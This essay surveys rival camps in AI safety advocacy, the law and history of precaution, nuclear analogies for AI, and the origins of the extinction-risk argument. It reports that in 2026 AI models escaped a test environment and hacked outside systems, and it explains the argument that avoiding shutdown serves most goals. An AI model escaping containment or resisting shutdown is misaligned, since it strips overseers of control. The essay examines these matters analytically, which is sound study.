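# Rival camps in AI safety advocacy: extinction risk, harmful output and precaution in the United States and Europe

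## The three camps, their names and the two political systems

Campaigners who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States and Europe disagree about what the danger is, and so about what governments should do. The extinction-risk camp fears that advanced AI could kill humanity or permanently disempower it. The present-harms camp objects to what AI systems already do to people, such as a hiring tool that marks down women or a chatbot that invents an accusation. The precautionary camp cares more about who must prove what before a product goes on sale than about which harm comes first. All three camps face opposition from the light-touch side, made up of companies, investors and politicians who oppose most new AI rules.

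### What each camp asks for

The extinction-risk camp made its best-known demand in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Over 30,000 people signed it, according to Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) in *Views on AI aren't binary*. Open letters are a typical tactic for this camp, which can draw on the authority of eminent computer scientists who support it, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

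A typical organisation in the present-harms camp is the Algorithmic Justice League, founded by the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini. A typical demand is that developers disclose how a system works and how it treats different groups of people. Two researchers from this camp, Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, developed this idea into "model cards", short documents that developers publish alongside a model. Justen notes in *A guide to the AI tribes* that the cards are now widely used. The camp's characteristic tactic is to test a system on people of different races or sexes and publish the gap in its errors, as researchers did in 2016 with facial recognition and with software that advises on prison sentences. In Europe, AlgorithmWatch does similar work and has also criticised the rival camp directly. Its *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) points to the $336 million that one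 foundation, Open Philanthropy, had directed to AI safety research. That complaint rests on the distraction argument, the claim that talk of extinction draws attention, money and law away from harms happening now.

"Language policing" is a critics' label for efforts to restrict what AI systems and platforms may say. It describes one part of the camp's programme. The magazine City Journal gives the example of a user who asks ChatGPT for the name of a character in *Huckleberry Finn*, where the name contains a racial slur and the dispute is whether the chatbot should print it, refuse, or pretend not to know. But the label leaves out most of the rest of the programme, including wrongful matches by police cameras, biased sentencing scores and the low pay of the Kenyan contractors who did traumatic work for OpenAI, because these issues do not concern speech.

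The precautionary camp wants governments to treat AI as a hazardous technology. Its clearest spokesman is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's standard textbook. According to Tanit Koch, a columnist for *The New World*, Russell's rule is that a developer must show before release that the risk of losing control of the system is below a fixed threshold, much as society accepts a one-in-a-million yearly risk of a nuclear meltdown. The camp's main tactic is to compare AI with nuclear power, aircraft and medicines, and Russell makes this comparison at international summits.

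The numbers in the comparison are imprecise. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) reports him saying that European nuclear plants must keep their risk of failure below one in ten million a year, which is ten times stricter than the figure in Koch's column. He added that some companies put the extinction risk from their own technology at 10 to 20%, that engineers had told him 60 or 70%, and that the industry was therefore "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million". Those figures give a factor of one to seven million, and they compare a yearly risk with a risk that has no stated period. The gap is huge either way, but a regulator would have to set one threshold and say how a company could show that it had met it. In *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), an interview with the German business daily Handelsblatt, Russell says companies must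 prove that their systems are safe and benefit people, but he concedes that "safe" is much harder to define for AI than for an aeroplane.

Precaution is more a shared position than a set of organisations. The organisation closest to it is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose president, according to NDTV, is Russell, and even its name combines the vocabularies of the other two camps. People come to the position from many backgrounds. *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's former safety lead wants "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" before the most advanced models are released. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, Russell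 interpreted the call as a demand for a barrier that developers may cross only after demonstrating safety. Russell also told the interviewer in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl* (Gilman) that the White House had begun to discuss with the laboratories a regime like that of the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines before sale, though this is his second-hand account of private talks. The phrase "AI Chernobyl", which Hinton took up in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming* (Kennedy, 2026), refers to a feared accident, not a group.

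### Where the boundaries fall

None of these camps has a membership list. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, even argues that nobody can define the AI safety community precisely, because only shared worries unite it. Anyone who describes the field therefore has to choose where to draw the lines between camps.

Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, a 2023 essay by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, sorts people by the language they use. "Doomsayers" talk about safety and fear a godlike superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. "Reformers" talk about ethics or integrity and fight racist policing and sexist hiring. "Warriors" talk about national security and competition with China, some sincerely and some for money. Schneier and Sanders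 say they agree with the reformers, and they describe that camp in more detail. Their warriors include both company heads who asked for regulation and investors who fought it.

A post on the web forum LessWrong from the same year, *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, also has three groups, but replaces the warriors with "boosters", who fear that regulation will cost humanity the benefits of AI. The post is most useful on alliances, because on nearly every big question two of the groups combine against the remaining one:

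- "Doomers" and "realists" (roughly the present-harms camp) agree that boosters play down serious risks.
- Realists and boosters agree that extinction should not be a large worry now.
- Doomers and boosters agree that AI is advancing very fast and might match human abilities in general within a few years.

One commenter objected that the scheme has no place for the heads of the big laboratories, who say publicly that AI may be catastrophic and build it anyway. This omission is serious because much of the later argument is about them.

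Bristow and colleagues call the simpler division between "Ethics" and "Alignment" (the work of making an AI system do what people want) a false binary. They suggest that the root difference between the two sides is that people in Alignment generally expect that someone will eventually be able to build autonomous systems beyond anyone's control, while people in Ethics think this negligibly likely in the foreseeable future. If so, much of the quarrel over money and urgency follows from that difference. The two sides also have different values. Alignment leans utilitarian and counts future generations among the people to protect, whereas Ethics gives priority to those who carry the heaviest burdens today.

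Bristow and colleagues counter this with a long list of points on which the two sides agree. Both doubt that the companies will act responsibly, want impact assessments and outside regulation, and support many of the same policies. Many people also hold a mix of views that fits neither stereotype. The practical worry is that once people sort themselves into two camps, the few who would vouch for the other side disappear. I find the case against the stereotypes persuasive, but readers cannot check all of it because the paper withholds some references to protect individuals.

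Later classifications have more groups but still differ on where particular people belong. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) separates "safetyists", who research AI risk and campaign for regulation, from effective altruists, members of a movement for doing the most good with one's resources, who mostly provide the funding. It lists Eliezer Yudkowsky among the effective altruists, although he is a researcher and advocate, which fits its description of a safetyist. Justen keeps both groups under "AI safety" but separates Yudkowsky's followers from the network around Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Justen discloses working for a journalism centre that Coefficient Giving funds. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute has since divided the extinction-risk camp differently, into those who would race to superintelligence safely and those who would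 not race at all.

Another map, *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026, updated on 6 November), comes from the Higher Ground Institute, itself an advocacy body in American politics. It counts six factions: the Tech Right, AI Safety, AI Ethics, AI Populists, MAGA Populists (from Donald Trump's "Make America Great Again" base) and Pragmatists. It focuses on money and votes, and records that AI Ethics, the MAGA Populists and the Pragmatists had no election committees spending in 2026. The AI Populists are a new kind of faction, which an earlier edition (Gage, *The AI Factions*) defines by the question of who has power, while every other faction starts from the question of what AI is. The same edition shows why a shared vocabulary helps so little, since "safety" means preventing extinction to AI Safety, preventing discrimination to AI Ethics and protecting children to the MAGA Populists, while the Tech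 Right takes it as a disguised attempt by large companies to write rules that suit them.

| Typology | Nearest to the extinction-risk camp | Nearest to the present-harms camp | Other groups | Where Stuart Russell's views fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schneier on Security, 2023 | Doomsayers | Reformers | Warriors | Doomsayers, with some reformer concerns |
| *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, 2023 | Doomers | Realists | Boosters | Doomers, where the post lists him by name |
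| Bristow and colleagues, 2024 | Alignment | Ethics | Many, including accelerationists and open-source developers | Partly in each |
| Texas Public Radio, 2026 | Safetyists, effective altruists | AI ethics | Among others, accelerationists and the populist right | Safetyists, with some AI ethics concerns |
| Gage, November 2026 | AI Safety | AI Ethics | Tech Right, AI Populists, MAGA Populists, Pragmatists | AI Safety, with some AI Ethics concerns |

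Russell signed the pause letter of 2023, which puts him with the extinction-risk camp. On a World Economic Forum podcast, he gave a precautionary reason for signing, that regulation needed time to catch up with the technology. In *TI pioneer*, an interview with the Estonian public broadcaster ERR, he also criticised two present-day problems, chatbots that flatter their users and schools where children let a machine do their thinking. The label "doomer" describes his fears accurately but leaves out most of what he asks governments to do.

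No group in the table takes proof before release as its defining demand. Justen's test for a "tribe" suggests why. Members of a tribe must share beliefs about AI, a sense of camaraderie and some infrastructure, such as annual events, funders or forums. Advocates of precaution share beliefs about AI but have rather little camaraderie or infrastructure.

### How the United States makes AI policy

A bill becomes federal law when both chambers of Congress, the House of Representatives and the Senate, pass the same text and the president signs it, or when two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. Sponsors of a contested measure therefore often try to attach it to a larger bill that Congress can hardly refuse to pass. Opponents of state AI laws tried this twice in 2025 to get preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws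 on the same subject. Justen describes how an alliance of left-wing Democrats and populist Republicans defeated both attempts.

An executive order is quicker and weaker. It instructs federal agencies, and a later president can revoke it. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, wrote that the order "neutered" the states' ability to regulate AI. That overstates its legal effect, because an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, which stands until a court blocks it, Congress overrides it or the state changes it. The word is fairer as a description of the pressure on state legislators, who now have to consider the threat of a lawsuit and a loss of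 funds.

State legislatures pass their own bills, which the governor signs or vetoes. With Congress inactive, much of the lawmaking has moved to the states. In *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington*, Pigman (2026) counted hundreds of AI proposals across dozens of states.

Campaigners try to influence all these bodies through organisations with different legal powers. A charity may publish research and do some lobbying but may not support candidates. A "social welfare" non-profit may lobby freely and spend some of its money on elections, generally without naming its donors publicly. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but it may not give to candidates and must report its donors. Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours light-touch regulation, has received money from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

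Even reporters confuse these groups' legal forms. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action in February 2026. Pigman called the group a super PAC and added that its funders can remain anonymous. Gage describes it as a non-profit with PACs attached, which fits the anonymity better.

### The European Union, and Britain outside it

The European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), has a near-monopoly on proposing EU laws. Its proposals go to the European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and to the Council, which consists of ministers from the 27 national governments. Parliament and the Council each settle their own amendments. Negotiators from the three institutions then meet behind closed doors, in a "trilogue", to agree on a single text, and Parliament and the Council vote on it. In the Council, most laws need the support of 55% of the member states, representing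 65% of the EU's population. A regulation, such as the AI Act of 2024, then applies directly in every member state. The institutions must repeat this procedure to postpone or soften a duty in a regulation.

Much remains undecided after the vote, because EU product laws state their requirements in general terms and European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, write the technical detail. Once the Commission has accepted a standard and published its reference, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. So a campaigner can win a clause in Parliament, lose part of it in the trilogue and then find that a committee of engineers will decide what the rest means. Companies know this process well. During the negotiations over the AI Act, according to Schneier and Sanders, large American firms pleaded for their general-purpose AI, meaning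 models that can do many different tasks, to be exempt from the strictest rules.

Britain left the EU in January 2020 and has no vote in any of these institutions. The AI Act is not British law, though a British company that sells an AI system in the EU has to comply with it. In Britain, a government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually pass the bills it wants, so the decisive step is often persuading ministers to introduce one. Ministers can also act without a new statute, as they did when they set up the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models but has no legal power to stop a company from releasing them.

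## Nuclear accidents and the law of precaution, 1979–2012

The precautionary camp draws on the histories of reactor accidents and environmental law, which overlap less than the camp implies in its speeches. Governments were licensing reactors decades before any treaty included a precautionary principle, and the principle came out of disputes about pollution and food.

### What the accidents did to nuclear policy

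On 28 March 1979, a stuck valve and operator mistakes caused part of the core to melt at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. The containment building kept in almost all the radioactive material, and official studies traced no deaths among nearby residents to the accident. Public opinion still turned against nuclear power. More than half of Americans supported building more nuclear plants in the early 1970s, but nearly two-thirds opposed it by 1984, according to *The United States Must Avoid AI’s Chernobyl Moment* (2025), an essay from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

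The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal body that licenses reactors, suspended new operating licences for almost a year, then required better control rooms, more operator training and evacuation plans for the surrounding area. Congress passed no ban. Utilities stopped ordering reactors, but orders had begun to dry up before the accident as demand for electricity slowed and building costs rose, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. CNAS repeats a figure of a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide associated with Three Mile Island, but part of that fall had causes that predated the accident.

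The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 was far worse. The reactor had no Western-style containment building, and the wind carried fallout across Europe. In November 1987 Italians voted on the state's power to impose a nuclear site on an unwilling town, payments to towns that accepted one, and the national utility's share in reactors abroad. Large majorities voted against the industry on all three questions. None asked whether to close the plants, but politicians took the result as a rejection of nuclear power in general, and by 1990 Italy had closed its last reactors. A second referendum, three months after the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, stopped a plan to build new ones.

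West Germany finished the reactors it was already building and ordered no more. The federal government created an environment ministry within weeks of Chernobyl, and the Social Democrats, then in opposition, adopted a policy of abandoning nuclear power. In 2002, governing with the Greens, they passed a law to phase it out gradually. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, but reversed itself after Fukushima and closed eight at once. The last three shut in April 2023. The political dispute that ended after Fukushima had begun with Chernobyl 25 years earlier, although CNAS presents the closure of all 17 German reactors as a result of Fukushima.

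### How precaution became law

The legal idea of precaution also came from Germany, where a clean-air law of the 1970s required the authorities to take precautions (*Vorsorge*) against pollution before anyone had proved the damage. In June 1992, governments including that of the United States adopted a declaration with a similar rule at the United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro. Under its Principle 15, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against damage that may be serious or irreversible.

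The members of the European Community signed the Maastricht Treaty in the same year as the Rio Declaration. Unlike the declaration, the treaty is legally binding. It made the precautionary principle a basis of European environmental policy but did not define it. The Commission tried to clarify the principle in a communication in February 2000, after the crisis over mad cow disease and a long trade dispute with the United States about hormone-treated beef. The communication extended the principle to the health of people, animals and plants. It required precautionary measures to be proportionate, consistent with earlier measures and open to revision as the science improves, and it required officials to compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of not acting. Makers of medicines and pesticides already had to prove safety before sale. Lawmakers could ask the same of others case by case,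 but the Commission refused to make that a general rule.

Wiener and Rogers (2002), in *Comparing precaution in the United States and Europe*, distinguish several versions of the precautionary principle. Most arguments about AI depend on the difference between a weak and a strong one. Under the weak version, the Rio rule, uncertainty does not excuse inaction, and the authority then decides on costs and benefits as usual. The strong version forbids an activity until its promoter has shown that the risk is acceptably low. In the 1998 Wingspread Statement, a group of mostly American scholars and activists endorsed something close to this, placing the burden of proof on the promoter. Critics usually have the strong version in mind. In *Regulating AI*, an interview for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Pethokoukis and Howell (2024) discuss precaution as a rule that allows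 a technology only if it is guaranteed to cause no harm, or harm below a prescribed level.

An invented example shows how the two versions can lead to different decisions. A company wants to sell a new industrial solvent. The best available guess is a 2% chance that it is toxic, in which case five years of use would eventually kill 1,000 people. Monitoring the workers' health would cost €6 million and cut that toll to 200. Proper testing would take the same five years, during which factories would keep using the old solvent, which causes fires that kill ten people a year.

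| Decision (all numbers invented) | Deaths if the solvent is harmless | Deaths if it is toxic | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell it freely | 0 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Sell it and monitor workers | 0 | 200 | 4 |
| Ban it until testing is complete | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Under the weak version, the authority may not wait for the first deaths before acting. Monitoring is expected to save 16 lives at €375,000 each, which is cheap by the standards of most health ministries, so the authority lets the company sell the solvent but requires monitoring. Suppose the strong version sets the limit at a 0.1% chance of toxicity. The company cannot meet that limit, so the authority bans the solvent, and the expected death toll is 46 higher.

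Defenders of the ban reply that the 2% is only a guess. If the real chance is above 25%, the ban leads to fewer deaths than monitored sale. Even at 2%, the weak version would also recommend a ban if a toxic solvent would kill a million people instead of a thousand, because monitored sale would have an expected toll of 4,000 even if monitoring still prevented four-fifths of the deaths. So anyone who believes that AI has a substantial chance of killing everybody can justify strict rules by ordinary arithmetic. The strong version is needed when people cannot agree on the chance, because it decides which side loses out while they argue.

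### Whether Europe is the cautious side

Journalists have long treated caution as a European trait. Wiener (2014) collected examples, including "Precaution is for Europeans" from the *New York Times* in 2003 and a *Washington Post* writer's reference to "a pervasive technophobia". Scholars who studied the question had mostly generalised from well-known disputes, such as the one over genetically modified food.

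Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, compared European and American rules on 100 randomly chosen risks. They drew these from a list of 2,878 distinct risks, which they compiled by pooling hundreds of lists, mostly from academic work, and merging duplicates. For each year from 1970 to 2004, a risk scored +1 if the European rules were stricter, −1 if the American rules were stricter, and 0 if the two were equal or the researchers couldn't tell. Two researchers scored every risk separately, then agreed on a common score and weighted it by their confidence in it.

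The average over the whole period was 0.04 with the weights and −0.02 without them, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. The two sides were equally strict throughout on 33 of the 100 risks, including 12 for which the team found no information on any rules. Europe was always stricter on 11 risks and the United States on nine. Europe became relatively stricter on 21 and the United States on 14, while the remaining 12 went back and forth or followed some other pattern. From about 1990 the average shifted towards greater European strictness, but only by as much as if three to six risks in a hundred had switched sides outright.

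Even this small drift is uncertain. The two researchers' separate scores differed by 0.10 on average, about as much as the drift, although both sets of scores moved towards Europe after 1990. Hammitt and colleagues also note that older European rules were harder for an American team to find, which could make early Europe look laxer than it was. They scored the rules as enacted and did not examine enforcement. They gave every risk the same weight, however many people it killed.

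David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, studied prominent cases and reached a different conclusion. In *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), a summary of his book for The Regulatory Review, he argues that the United States was usually stricter from 1960 to 1990, for example on pesticides, car emissions and the approval of new drugs. After 1990 the EU became the stricter side. It banned hormones in beef and antibiotics in animal feed, limited genetically modified crops and passed a comprehensive chemicals law. Vogel gives three related causes. Europeans became more alarmed about such risks than Americans. Regulation became a partisan issue in Washington, where Republican presidents had once expanded it, but not in Brussels. And American policymakers increasingly tried to avoid regulating harmless things, while European policymakers, after several scandals, tried to avoid missing harmful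 ones. European standards still reached Americans, because California and other states copied them and global companies applied them to all their products.

Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013), in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, reject the idea of a general shift. They rely on the random sample and on the case studies in *The Reality of Precaution*, a 2011 book edited by Jonathan Wiener and three colleagues. Europe became more precautionary on genetically modified food, toxic chemicals and climate change, while the United States became more precautionary on tobacco, fine particles in the air, terrorism and mad cow disease, where it adopted very strict rules on who could give blood. In a synthesis of the book for the Jacques Delors Institute, also titled *The Reality of Precaution*, Fabry and Garbasso (2014) likewise describe precaution as occasional and selective on both sides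 of the Atlantic.

Vogel replied that he had studied only important risks caused by business. Wiener and colleagues then checked their own sample of 100 risks and found that at least 80 were caused by business, and that only five of those 80 showed the full reversal from American to European strictness. They also challenged his third cause, because American presidents had required cost-benefit analysis of new rules about a decade before the supposed turn in 1990, and the EU adopted a similar practice in 2001.

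Vogel's better point is that risks differ in importance. One risk can kill more people than fifty others together, and the random sample cannot capture that. But the United States was more precautionary about two of the deadliest risks in either book, tobacco and fine particles. His account describes the famous quarrels of the 1990s and 2000s well, and these shaped how each side sees itself, but it does not describe regulation as a whole. Both books also reject the idea that Americans or Europeans have a fixed attitude to risk, and nobody could have deduced from the history of beef or tobacco how either side would treat AI.

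### The risk of not acting

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to precaution in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He accepts the weak version but argues that the strong version gives no guidance, because every option carries risks. Banning a drug may kill patients it would have saved, and closing a reactor may mean burning more coal, so a rule against creating any serious risk forbids the ban as well as the drug. Sunstein thinks people miss this because they look only at risks that come easily to mind, such as a meltdown, and not at ones like a slightly higher rate of lung disease.

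An essay in The Globalist makes a similar argument with a thought experiment about what would have happened to electricity, engines or medicines if the lawmakers of 1850 had required proof of absolute safety, including long-term effects, before anyone could sell a new technology. The argument works against requiring absolute safety, but few regulators require that. The essay's example of American drug approval, where excessive strictness caused harmful delays, is closer to real policy.

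Germany's nuclear exit became the standard test of Sunstein's objection. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha compared electricity production after 2011 with an estimate of what it would have been had the reactors stayed open. Fossil-fuel plants and imports replaced most of the lost power. In a 2019 working paper, they estimated that the extra air pollution caused about 1,100 deaths a year. At that rate, the exit would cause more deaths in under four years than the roughly 4,000 that Russell, as reported by Gilman, attributes to Chernobyl. Other estimates of Chernobyl's toll are several times higher.

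Supporters of the nuclear exit can reply that coal caused the deaths and that Germany could have closed its coal plants first. They would be right, but they would also be conceding Sunstein's main point, that someone should have compared coal and nuclear power before choosing which to close first. They can also reply that the death toll shrinks as wind and solar power replace coal, so no one should project the yearly figure far into the future.

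There are also replies on principle. The Commission's 2000 communication already requires officials to weigh the costs of acting, so Sunstein's objection does not apply to the version of the precautionary principle that the EU says it uses. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a narrower principle. He would choose the option with the least bad worst case, but only when decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care little about the gains they might give up and face outcomes they could not accept. Sunstein himself proposed a special rule for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, and the extinction-risk camp says that AI is such a case. The light-touch side would dispute that AI meets Gardiner's second condition, because it expects enormous gains from AI, including new medicines, and would not give them up lightly.

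### The nuclear analogy applied to AI

In April 2021, Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, used the nuclear comparison to argue that "AI for good" projects do not solve the problem of regulation. She argued that good uses do not cancel out bad ones, since governments would have to control nuclear weapons even if every reactor were perfectly safe and clean. She also argued that good uses have hazardous by-products, because the data and methods behind useful services also let a government work out how people will vote, or who is likely to start an opposition party or expose wrongdoing. Bryson's fears are those of the present-harms camp, so the analogy is not used only by people who worry about extinction. She credits the scholar Luke Stark with a similar comparison in 2019, between facial recognition and plutonium.

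Other critics accept that AI is dangerous but think campaigners compare it to the wrong nuclear danger. *Today's AI Threat*, an article from CISAC, Stanford University's centre for international security, objects to comparisons with a nuclear strike, which is sudden and total. It proposes nuclear winter as a better model, a slow and uncertain chain of disruptions to systems everyone depends on, and counts disinformation and political polarisation among the disruptions already under way. The choice of model affects policy because a slow cascade calls for constant monitoring and repair rather than a barrier put in place before a single explosion.

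Campaigners and policy analysts also use "Chernobyl" in two senses. Hinton and Russell use it to mean the accident itself. In his conversation with Gilman, Russell gave the examples of an engineered pathogen and a cyberattack that shuts down a national power grid or freezes a country's banks for weeks. He estimated that the original Chernobyl cost roughly a trillion dollars, and that Covid-19 killed 20 million people and cost 16 trillion dollars, so "Chernobyl-scale" covers a very wide range.

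CNAS was mainly worried about how the public and politicians would react to an AI accident. One large disaster, it argued, could destroy public trust, stall American innovation and let other countries take the lead, much as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl turned the public against nuclear power. It therefore wanted the government to prevent accidents and criticised reported plans to dismantle the federal AI Safety Institute, but in the same essay it warned against heavy regulation based on "speculative fears". People who fear the accident itself would accept years of delay to avoid it, whereas those who fear the backlash want enough safety to keep the industry growing and would count years of delay as a large part of the damage.

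In NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, Russell also says that the head of one AI company told him a Chernobyl-scale disaster would be the best case, because it would get governments to regulate. He explains more fully in Noema's *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* that the executive does not expect governments to act before such a disaster. Russell does not name the executive in these interviews, so all the published versions rely on Russell's account of a private conversation.

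The historical record only partly supports the executive. American drug law did follow disasters: a poisonous medicine led to the 1938 act, and the thalidomide birth defects led to the 1962 act. But the United States required licences for civilian reactors from the 1950s, before any had melted down. In 2026, according to Gilman, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its new model, Fable 5, three days after release because of the cyberattack skills it had shown in testing, although no disaster had happened. The government lifted the restrictions a few weeks later, so the case shows that officials can act early, but not that they will keep restrictions in place.

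Russell's own proposal amounts to a licensing system, and his argument for it starts from the companies' incentives. He told Noema that a chief executive who stopped alone would lose his investors and his job. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both said that they would stop if everyone else did, but only governments can arrange that. At the New Delhi summit in February, Russell said that leaving the matter to the companies lets them play "Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Fortune, 2026). He also considers a slower race inadequate, and told NDTV that slowing down was like driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wants governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each kind of consequence and to require proof before an AI system is released, as they already do for aeroplanes and medicines.

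Howell objects, in her interview with Pethokoukis, that AI lacks the conditions that make those regimes work. The people at risk from a medicine are the people who take it, and its maker has tested for known kinds of harm. The developer of a general-purpose model does not know everything the model can do and, if others can download and modify it, does not control who uses it. Howell also argues that rules written for the wrong danger may do harm, as when the old requirement that a man with a flag walk ahead of a motor car got pedestrians used to watching the man instead of the car. She adds that only the richest companies could afford to comply. Pethokoukis and Howell are reassured by a Stanford count of just 123 AI incidents in 2023, but nuclear power also had a good record until 1979, and a count of past incidents is little help in estimating the risk of a rare catastrophe.

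Even for reactors, engineers have to calculate the risk limit that Russell cites from the failure rates of valves, pumps and people. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five have suffered severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is roughly one per 4,000 reactor-years, compared with the one in ten million that Russell gives for European plants. Newer designs should do much better than the old average, but regulators have to trust the calculation, and nobody yet has an equivalent calculation for an AI system.

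Another difficulty is deciding when to require a licence. Russell speaks mostly of release, but in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped from an isolated testing environment and hacked into outside systems, which CNAS has since called a "warning shot". A licence for release would have come too late to stop this. The older regimes require permission earlier. A drug company needs it before trying a new medicine on people, and an American utility needs approval both before it builds a reactor and before it runs one.

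## The extinction-risk camp forms, 2000–2016

The fear of losing control of AI is older than any organisation that campaigns about it. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good predicted that a machine cleverer than people would design still cleverer ones. He wrote that it would be the last invention humanity needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. That condition later became the central concern of the extinction-risk camp, whose founders began as enthusiasts who wanted such a machine built as soon as possible.

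### From enthusiasm to alarm

In the mid-1990s, several people who would help form the extinction-risk camp met on the Extropians mailing list, whose members hoped that technology would free people from the limits of human biology, a view called transhumanism. According to Justen, the list included Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Many on the list looked forward to a "singularity", when machines more intelligent than people would transform the world. In 1998 Yudkowsky declared that reaching it as fast as possible was the "Interim Meaning of Life".

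Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to speed the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. By 2001 he was asking how to design a machine that would be benevolent and stay that way, but never found an answer that satisfied him. The institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, turned to that problem, and his blog posts grew into the web forum LessWrong.

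Bostrom took similar ideas into academic philosophy. According to Crary (2026), a critic of the movement, Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and coined the term "existential risk" in 2002, when he feared that humanity would lose its potential to develop into something posthuman. He founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. *Dinosaurs, Dodos, Humans?* (Bostrom, 2006), which appeared in the World Economic Forum's annual publication, defined existential risk as anything that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. This definition would also cover a permanent tyranny. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) became the camp's standard text and won over readers in the technology industry, including Elon Musk.

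Some critics treat this ancestry as the main fact about the camp. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, calls the charitable movement that later funded much of the camp's work a "Trojan horse for transhumanism". The ancestry explains who joined early and why they talked about colonising space, but it isn't evidence of whether the danger is real. Stuart Russell came to similar fears without being part of the mailing list.

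The link to the AI companies is more awkward for the camp. At a party after its Singularity Summit in 2010, Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel, who gave them their first major funding within weeks. Émile Torres spent ten years in the movement before turning against it. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Torres argues that without the movement's ideas almost nobody would be discussing artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people across most mental work. The Thiel story supports only the weaker claim that the camp helped the first big AGI company early on. Faster chips and the commercial success of machine learning would probably have drawn others to AGI anyway.

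### The argument, premise by premise

Bostrom's best-known illustration is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It keeps finding more material to turn into paperclips, including the material people need to live, though it doesn't hate anyone. The story is deliberately silly, and the argument behind it has four premises, each of which could be false independently of the others.

**A capable system could have almost any goal.** Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis. For example, reversing one sign in a chess program's scoring would make it as skilled at losing as it was at winning. Some philosophers reply that a sufficiently rational mind would recognise moral truths and act on them. A more damaging reply is that the thesis concerns only what is possible. Companies train models on human writing and discard versions that customers dislike, so they do not pick goals at random.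 The thesis therefore undercuts the hope that a very clever machine would automatically be kind, but it doesn't establish how likely a real system is to have a bad goal.

**Acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown help achieve most goals.** The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued this in 2008, and Bostrom named it instrumental convergence. Suppose a machine can bring about one final outcome by letting people switch it off, or any of three others by staying on. If its preferences among the four are random, it will prefer shutdown only one time in four. If staying on offers 999 outcomes, it will prefer shutdown one time in a thousand. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general result of this kind in 2021, for idealised agents that always choose the best available plan.

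The word "random" is again the weak point, because training shapes a system's preferences. An AI system also may not need to have lasting preferences at all. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 that developers could build "tools", like a map program that calculates a route but doesn't drive the car. That objection is weaker now that companies sell agents that act on their own. A related idea from the engineer Eric Drexler has held up better. He expects advanced AI to consist of many services with limited tasks, and a system with one short task has little use for power after its deadline. The protection this offers depends on how long and open-ended the tasks become.

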